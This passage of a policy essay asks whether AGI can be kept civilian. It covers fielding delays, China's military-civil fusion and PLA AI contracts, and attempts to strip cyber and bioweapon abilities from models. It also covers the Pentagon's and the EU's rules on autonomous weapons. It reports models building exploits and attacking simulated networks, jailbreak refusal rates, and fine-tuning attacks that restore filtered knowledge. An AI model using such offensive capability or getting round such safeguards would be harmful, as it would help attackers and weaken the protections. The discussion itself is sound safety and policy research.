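The main reply is that an AGI would close the gap between a general model and a fielded system on its own. Engineers, analysts and officials do most of that work, and an AGI could by definition do most of what they do. It could label images, write the software that connects the model to a radar, produce a smaller version for a drone, and draft the test plan, legal analysis and training manual. The US rules that Lugo and Davis studied require separate strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. A capable system might write all of them in an afternoon, so the reply is probably right about this part of the delay.

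Simulation could save more time. Helsing, a German defense company, says its Centaur system can learn "decades of virtual air combat experience" in 24 hours. But Helsing still put the software in a real Gripen fighter and flew it against a human pilot, with another person on board to supervise. An AGI could run more simulations and design better ones, but it would still need observations to know whether they resembled the actual war. If an enemy had repainted its vehicles or moved them under trees, someone would have to collect new sensor data to find out.

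Hardware would also take time. An AGI might design a better drone overnight, but a factory would have to build it and an army would have to ship it to the front. Advanced robots could eventually speed that up, but until then a system that works entirely in software would mostly save design time.

AGI could make testing harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that existing methods depend on assumptions about a system's behavior that agents weaken by design. The result also depends partly on how much operators rely on the system. An AGI that chooses its own approach could behave in many more ways than a program that only labels vehicles. The AGI might also cope better with unfamiliar terrain than today's programs do, but an army could confirm that only by testing it. Commanders could save time by skipping the tests or removing the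 operators, but they would be trusting a weapon they didn't understand.

An AGI could prepare the paperwork, but officials would still decide whether to release classified data or approve a weapon. That decision could take years or an hour. A civilian charter can slow it by requiring someone to overrule the charter openly, but it can't guarantee that nobody will.

Target recognition is a favorable example for this side because it depends heavily on sensors, weapons and terrain. Hickey expects civilian and military models to be most alike in scientific and engineering research, and he doubts that the constraints on drones will apply to military planning or weapons development. Cyber operations also need little special hardware. In those fields, an AGI that adapted itself might remove most of the technical delay, and keeping civilian and military uses apart would depend almost entirely on who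 had access to the system and what they allowed it to do.

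## China's military-civil fusion and the case for not separating at all

China's policy of military-civil fusion assumes that separating the civilian and defense economies wastes talent and money, and that the state should end the separation. Most people who debate whether AGI can be kept civilian assume instead that keeping it civilian would be good.

The reasoning is largely economic. A country that separates civilian and military research pays for two sets of laboratories and engineers, and its army can't easily use civilian discoveries. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes two gains that Beijing hopes for. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could draw on the technology of the whole economy, and private bidders would put pressure on the inefficient state-owned companies that make its weapons. The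 case for fusion looks especially good for AI, because civilian companies build most of the leading models. Fusion is an attempt to push Hickey's ratio toward 1, so that a civilian advance is also a military one.

### From civil-military integration to a national strategy

The policy began in 1978 as Deng Xiaoping's "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods. The aim was to help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and officials under him studied how other countries, including the United States, combined their military and civilian sectors. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019) finds both parallels and differences between the American and Chinese approaches.

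Early in Xi Jinping's rule, a Party communiqué called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research, production and maintenance. Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chair of a new Party commission to oversee it. The government's AI plan that year listed fusion among its main tasks. A national investment fund followed, and provincial governments have put money into individual firms.

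Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but think the goals have stayed the same. Officials now refer instead to building an "integrated national strategic system", and Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress used a version of that phrase. So a search for the older term in recent Chinese documents would probably understate how active the policy is.

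### How it works for AI

The PLA advertises much of its unclassified procurement online, and private firms can bid on it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies and tax incentives for civilian firms that adapt their products for military use, along with short development schedules that make experiments cheap. A firm that completes a public contract may get access to invitation-only ones, which can be more profitable than civilian sales.

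Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is close to the kind of company Beijing wants military-civil fusion to produce. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and two regional governments invested in it. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has since flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to McFaul and colleagues, the sale was one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

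Universities are another channel for military-civil fusion. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, have worked with the PLA for decades, but ordinary civilian universities take part too. Tsinghua University has agreements with two state-owned missile and space companies, and in 2017 it announced a laboratory dedicated to military-civil fusion. In a 2022 speech, the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University promoted his university's contribution to the policy. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the university won contracts for a maritime "kill-web", for tracking fast-moving targets, and for generating designs for underwater drones.

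Companies also help write technical standards. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all have representatives on an AI standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the Seven Sons. The committee gives the firms and the ministry regular contact, but companies in many countries help write standards, and doing so is not in itself military work.

Finally, Chinese firms have legal duties to assist the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Neither article orders a company to design weapons, but an agency that wanted a developer's model weights could probably cite both articles, and the developer would have little legal ground to refuse. The United States can also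 compel companies to act under the Defense Production Act, but an American company can challenge an order in an independent court.

### Who wins the PLA's contracts

The best public evidence on how military-civil fusion works in practice comes from McFaul and colleagues at CSET, who collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a subset by hand. They found that at least 1,560 organizations had won a contract, and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. They called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not report state ownership.

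Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, a little under half of the group's total. Research institutions won 423, and almost half of those went to the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. Some universities with little known connection to the military also won contracts, including East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated "low risk".

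Private firms have entered the market, but mostly through small contracts. Where the notices gave a value, state-owned companies had won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties.

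The sample leaves out classified contracts, which presumably include many of the most important ones. The label "nontraditional" also overstates some vendors' independence from the state. iFlytek Digital, the vendor with the most contracts, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that played a key role in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. After it was sold, its owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other vendors also have indirect ties to the state.

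The study can't establish that fusion caused any of this. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors date from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy, but Chinese technology companies were also growing quickly for other reasons. The Chinese military would probably have bought AI from some of them even without the policy.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Most of those contracts were for particular tools, such as drone simulators and image-processing software. The PLA has also been trying to buy systems built on general-purpose models, which are closer to AGI. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Private firms won most of the contracts. These documents are few compared with the roughly 25,000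 notices the procurement platform posts every day.

In an investigation published in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of the tenders that Cheung had counted. By 2026 the PLA was naming more models. Two US House committees found a request from that May to run Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a military network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack", and another that month called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) adds that the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

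A procurement notice is good evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy, but much weaker evidence that a contractor delivered the system or that soldiers rely on it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this. The evidence of use in research is better. A senior designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters told Chinese media in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek.

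Most of the evidence that the AI companies themselves are helping the PLA consists of allegations. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another AI developer. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

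The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, and Alibaba sued. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) describes the evidence the Pentagon submitted, which is mostly news reports and other public records. The strongest evidence of a military connection is probably Alibaba's joint venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, to provide precise satellite positioning. Alibaba gave up its 50 percent share in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control a large stake. Other evidence concerns censorship, which is not a military use. Alibaba denies any affiliation with the military and argues that obeying Chinese law isn't evidence of one.

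Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The PLA can therefore use them without the developer's help or permission, so a tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show whether DeepSeek cooperates. Chinese military researchers have also adapted an open model from Meta, an American company with no obligation to take part in China's military-civil fusion. Some of the policy's apparent success comes from developers publishing weights, which any army can use.

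### Effective system or aspiration?

*The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) describes fusion as a whole-of-society effort that has sped up the PLA's modernization. This account is more careful than that of American officials, who have sometimes described fusion as if it had already turned every Chinese technology company into an arm of the PLA.

*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for CNAS, is the standard corrective to misconceptions about the policy, such as the myth that Xi invented it. In a summary of the report, CNAS (2021) calls American concerns legitimate, because Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But it also criticizes the first Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an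 "active" participant in fusion, with scant evidence that the app had harmed national security. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) still described fusion to a congressional commission as a consequential part of Beijing's strategy that might have an especially large effect in new fields such as AI.

Later work supports parts of both readings. State-owned companies still have protection from competition, especially for major weapons, and McFaul and colleagues say newcomers face high barriers, including secrecy. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, can compete with state-owned firms because it is eligible for classified work. A startup without that eligibility can't bid for the same jobs.

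A firm's incentive to take military work depends on its size. A $170,000 contract may be worth having for a small drone company, especially if it leads to others. It is trivial for Alibaba, which could lose far more if foreign customers and investors came to see it as a military supplier. This suggests that small firms will seek military contracts and large ones will avoid them, which roughly matches the list of top contractors.

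PLA experts also disagree about the models themselves. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at an army academy who think DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms and warn that the more compact V3 sometimes recommends overly aggressive target assignments. Defense institutes complain of inconsistent response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. The PLA seems to face the same problems with testing and hardware that Lugo and Davis found in American programs, and military-civil fusion has not solved them.

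In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was pursuing AI in every domain of warfare, including tools to support commanders' decisions. On balance, fusion looks like a real policy that has had moderate results, giving the PLA more suppliers to choose from without displacing the old ones.

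This history counts against the claim that a general technology is military no matter who builds it. If civilian technology turned into military capability by itself, Beijing would hardly have needed a Party commission, subsidies and decades of reform to encourage it. But much of that effort went into factories and hardware, and software may move faster. In February 2025, only weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Norinco unveiled the P60, a self-driving combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, though it is unclear how much the model contributes to the vehicle.

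### What a rival's refusal to separate changes

A government that sees China refusing to separate civilian AI from military use may conclude that it would be too risky to separate them itself. Daily Sabah's *Soldiers without uniforms* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the United States has in effect connected them too, though through contracts and export restrictions rather than by mandate, as in China, and with more public debate. If so, Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. The more each side believes that restraint is useless, the less it restrains itself, which makes the other side's belief more accurate.

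Whether restraint is useless depends on its aim. One country acting alone can't do much to reduce the amount of AI in the world's armies, and it will need an agreement that the other side has reason to keep. But restraint can still serve aims that don't depend on China, even though the PLA buys software from Tsinghua. A university may want to protect its students from classified work, and a legislature may want to stop its own government from using AI to watch citizens.

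Separation is harder for a country that also wants to keep up militarily. It can do both if it funds a dedicated military program, but it will duplicate some work, and its military will get civilian advances later. These drawbacks may be tolerable while models are cheap to copy and several companies make good ones. They could be severe if one civilian laboratory had the only AGI and a separate military program was years behind. A rival's refusal to separate would then put great pressure on the government to take over the civilian system.

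Fusion also has disadvantages. After a congressional report on ties between Chinese universities and the defense sector, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies grew from 134 to 188 in June 2026 and now includes makers of solar panels and batteries. A country whose civilian companies can credibly say they are civilian should find it easier to keep foreign partners, customers and suppliers.

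That advantage lasts only if outsiders reward it. If Washington treats every large Chinese technology company as military, a company that turns down PLA work faces the same penalty as one that accepts it, and so has one less reason to refuse. McFaul and colleagues note that most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their sample were not under US sanctions, and they recommend restrictions based on evidence about particular organizations. Such restrictions would take longer to write than a blanket ban and would miss some suppliers, but Chinese firms would still benefit from staying civilian.

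## Whether military capability can be left out of a general system

The most direct way to keep an AGI civilian would be to build one that can't do military work. A military commander could not order it to do such work, and other countries would not have to trust a contract or charter forbidding it. But the system would also have to remain general-purpose. Developers have tried to leave dangerous abilities out of models in both cybersecurity and biology, with very different results.

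### Why defenders need an attacker's skills

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers didn't intend. An exploit is a working method for using that mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and notes that an attacker needs both.

Defenders need a good deal of both too. Noticing that a program fails to check its input is the same task whether the reader plans to add the check or exploit its absence. Defenders also have to find out whether a suspected flaw is real, and the surest way is to attack it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. The researchers tested the flaws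 on real systems and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had observed. A model that didn't understand how attacks work would have been little help with any of this.

A model can be good at finding software vulnerabilities before it is good at exploiting them. In early 2026 Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.6, found vulnerabilities well, but when Anthropic tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic therefore briefly had a model that was much more useful to defenders than to attackers, though only because it was bad at writing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the test with a newer general-purpose model and got 181 working exploits.

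Even Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. It failed to build a working exploit for one in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems isolated from one another.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They attribute them to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. If they are right, a developer who wanted a model that was excellent at programming but very bad at hacking would have to counteract the effects of training it to program.

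This is a company's account of its own model, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out ordinary programming data that includes a lot of security work. Someone would have to train a second version without the security material and compare the two to learn how much of the ability came from general gains. Still, the account is plausible. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning, which suggests the model needed little expert guidance.

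Anthropic has also tried to lower a model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities. While training Opus 4.7, its next public model, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" them. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is less advanced at cyber work than Mythos Preview, but gives no figures for how well the experiments worked. Opus 4.7 is also less capable in general, so its weaker hacking is little evidence that they did. Anthropic evidently did not want to rely on the reduction alone, because it released the model with filters that block high-risk requests and set up a verification program for security professionals who need more than the filters allow.

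### How capable the models have become

The UK government tests this kind of skill on simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

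*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is harder to attribute to luck because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, but in April the earlier version got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers.

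These were easy targets by military standards. The April networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses. It is also unclear how fast the ability is growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but this may have been a one-time jump.

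OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about one of its own products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, names GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
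- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It carried out a similar attack on an operating system. OpenAI was judging its own model and may have had a reason to exaggerate, since a reputation for dangerous skill can be good publicity. But the company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, a sacrifice that suggests it took the results seriously.

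Astra is also a general assistant that OpenAI offers through ChatGPT. So at least one leading developer now believes its general system has a serious offensive capability, and has chosen to restrict that capability rather than remove it.

### One model, several sets of permissions

OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but withhold its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get those first, followed by security workers in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. When OpenAI published Astra's scores on one exploit test, it noted that they reflected Daybreak access, not the default version. The public version is therefore less capable at hacking in practice, although the underlying model still has the skill.

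Part of the restriction comes from training the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs monitor for misuse and are stricter with accounts that look risky. OpenAI warns that these safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

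Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the high refusal rates defenders met across the leading models as companies tried to help them without also helping criminals. OpenAI responded by offering different customers three levels of access to GPT-5.5. The default version was for secure programming and patching, a version for verified defenders added work such as malware analysis, and a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for test attacks authorized by a system's owner.

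In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models, with what OpenAI calls safeguards tailored to authorized defensive work. Axios describes the same tier as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says the tier covers both offensive and advanced defensive tasks.

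Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mostly by limiting who could use it. It first gave the model only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, through a program called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

Vetting customers doesn't keep the military out. OpenAI gives NATO's core institutions access to its cyber models through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a month. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's models. The token count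 shows heavy use, but not what NATO used the models for or how well they worked.

OpenAI says that Daybreak is for authorized security work such as reviewing software and testing fixes. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, the head of the NATO agency, as saying that the tools also "enhance our operational advantage". OpenAI also supported the 2026 edition of Crossed Swords, an exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, where participants used Daybreak to build AI agents for "cyber operations". The 2025 exercise trained people in both defensive and "full-spectrum offensive" operations, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). The program evidently reaches people whose jobs include attacking, though this doesn't show that anyone used Daybreak to practice attacks in 2026.

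Testing can also lead to military use of general AI models. Under a US order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency tests AI models. The agency spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and to measure how well a model can hack, testers must be able to make it hack.

Completely removing a model's ability to find software flaws would also hurt defenders a lot. European agencies used several leading models to review 27 software projects, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 potential problems they assessed. A model that couldn't find those flaws would be no use to an attacker, but the flaws would remain in the software.

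### Removing knowledge of biology

Developers have a better chance of leaving out the ability to help make biological weapons, because some of the specific knowledge a weapon-maker would need appears in relatively few places. They can try to remove that material before training, so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents from the training data with a two-stage filter. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then selected which of those to drop. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Their stronger version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data.

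O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, those trained on filtered data scored about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, failed with less than a tenth as much. This resistance matters most when someone else holds the weights. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it was not very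 large in absolute terms. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since experts had spent more than $200,000 producing the dataset and tests they used. The difficulty of getting such data might stop a small group, but it would not stop a defense ministry.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show truly dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medicine and keep biology instead. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only to about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored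 roughly at chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in biology, the other sciences or the humanities. Filtering worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging, although the leading commercial models are far larger than any of these.

Both experiments measured the loss of general ability with standard tests, which may miss subtler damage. The loss also depends on what knowledge the developer has to give up. Rathi and Radford used medicine only as a stand-in, but a real model without medical knowledge would be a poor civilian product, and knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous can also help someone make a vaccine. Subjects also overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* tried two filters for removing biology from a model, and the stricter one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

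*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a different method, which directs a model's knowledge of a subject into a chosen set of parameters during training so that the developer can erase those parameters afterward. In principle, the developer could release the model without them to the public and keep the complete version for someone else.

### Looking it up and working it out

A model that never learned certain facts can still use them if they appear in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models answered well. A separate safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal handling of forbidden topics, largely prevented this. But none of their defenses withstood extra training combined with the passages. They add that a search tool that could give the model the missing facts could usually give them to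 a person too, so the model may add little in those cases.

They also see an advantage here for developers who keep their weights private. Such a developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate library that only trusted users could connect to the model. That would make the public version safer, but it would also make a military version easy to produce, because an army would just need the library.

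Models can also learn more than their developers meant to teach them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that misses such fragments may leave enough for a model to build on. A model that reasons well might not need the fragments if it could work out the missing facts from chemistry and general biology. The filtering experiments are weak evidence on this because their models were too small to do much reasoning.

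It is also unclear how much difference a model's knowledge makes in a laboratory. In a randomized trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main outcome between those who had help from AI and those who did not. A lack of hands-on skill may hold beginners back more than a lack of information does. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A state weapons program would also employ trained biologists rather than novices, and they might get much more out of a good model or might hardly need one.

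### Other fields, and more general systems

Most military work, like hacking, probably depends more on general abilities than on specialist knowledge of the kind virology requires. Planning an operation takes geography, arithmetic, scheduling and some guesses about how other people will react, and a system needs the same abilities to run a delivery company. Translation, intelligence analysis and most engineering also draw on abilities that civilian work needs. Filtering looks more promising for narrow bodies of knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen, toxic chemical or nuclear device. The removal proposed in the clause on novel bioweapons in Forethought's draft treaty therefore has some chance of working.

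Commercial models lack unpublished military facts, such as how a rival's missile launchers look on radar, even if no one filters their training data. The models also cannot work out these facts by reasoning from what they do know.

If the trend that Rathi and Radford found continues, filtering will remove knowledge more thoroughly from larger models, but those models will also be better at recovering it. A system that can do most cognitive work can presumably read a textbook, ask good questions and learn a subject it was never taught, as a bright graduate student can. Filtering an AGI might then only delay a determined user by some weeks of study, unless the missing facts were secret or took experiments to discover. Nobody has yet trained a filtered model capable enough to test this.

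## Where weapons, intelligence and support uses begin and end

Even if developers can't leave most military skills out of a general system, a government or a company can still try to limit how people use it. To do so, it needs categories that a soldier or a contracting officer can apply. Weapons, intelligence and support uses differ in what people do with the model's output. In weapons uses, the output helps someone choose a target or design a weapon; in intelligence uses, it informs a judgment about other people; and in support uses, it only helps an armed force run itself.

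### One task in four settings

Suppose a general model can find vehicles in aerial images and rank them by importance. Four people could use it as follows:

| Setting | Data | User | What makes a vehicle important | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | Drone photographs of a flooded town, emergency calls | Rescue coordinator | Someone is probably trapped in it | A boat goes to an empty car while people wait elsewhere |
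| Supply planning | Photographs of the army's own depots, repair records | Logistics officer | It needs fuel or parts soon | A convoy leaves late |
| Intelligence assessment | Satellite and radar images of a foreign army, intercepted messages | Analyst | Its movements are unusual | A government misjudges a neighbor's plans |
| Target nomination | The same images, plus the positions of friendly forces and civilians | Targeting officer | It is worth striking and may soon leave | The wrong people die |

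The model's weights could be identical in all four settings, although an army would probably train the model further on its own radar images. The chance of catching a mistake varies a lot between settings. A logistics officer can check the model's answer by walking through the depot, but an analyst misled by decoys may not learn the truth for years.

Intelligence assessment and target nomination are especially close, and *Stop Saying "AI"* treats both as kinds of "decision support". One of its examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Palantir claims the system can automatically alert users when the data meet conditions they have set. The same alert that a convoy has left its barracks is intelligence if it goes to an analyst, but close to target nomination if it goes to an artillery battery.

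An inspector who examined only the model could not tell weapons, intelligence and support uses apart. She would also have to know where the data came from, who received the output and what they were authorized to do with it.

### The Pentagon's test

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if software finds and tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator and decides when to fire.

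The operator may select a group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not, so an officer who tells a weapon to strike any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the machine.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some defensive weapons, including supervised systems that protect a base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The directive may not apply to a vehicle-ranking program in an analyst's office, because it covers only weapon systems. It also excludes all cyber capabilities.

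CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close part of this gap by treating a whole software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring target nomination under review. But officials would then have to decide how early in that sequence the weapon begins, since it could arguably include a satellite that photographs a road.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend on the rules for using it rather than on its design. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. A commander under time pressure could presumably lift those restrictions faster than an engineer could modify the weapon.

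Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) worried about waivers and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

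In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. That deadline has passed, apparently without a published replacement. Annual reviews could keep the definitions up to date, but a contract that relies on "Department policy" would then depend on rules the Department can rewrite every year.

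### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act exempts some AI systems based on their purpose. It doesn't apply to systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a private contractor. One reason for the exemption is that national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

The word "exclusively" matters when a system moves between military and civilian use. If an army lends its vehicle-finding software to the police or a rescue service, even temporarily, that use falls under the Act, and the borrower must make sure the system complies. If an army buys a rescue service's software, the Act doesn't cover the military use, though it still covers the civilian one. A company that sells one system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act doesn't restrict how an army uses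 the system.

So the Act can apply to a military system when it is used for civilian purposes, but not to the army's use of a civilian system. It also exempts all exclusively military software, whether it schedules an army's truck repairs or picks targets. CFG observes that the Act does not explicitly address military uses such as generating weapons. Europeans who want to allow support uses but forbid weapons uses would have to rely on something else, perhaps national law or a supplier's contract.

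### What the companies have promised

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications, which ruled out paperwork for an army as well as targeting. OpenAI then removed that phrase but still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or hurt people. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it dropped both pledges from its AI principles and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law.

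Anthropic accepts most military work but has insisted on two exclusions. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* lists them as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They still allow logistics, intelligence on foreigners, and software that suggests targets to a person. The Pentagon would not accept even these exclusions, and the dispute went to court.

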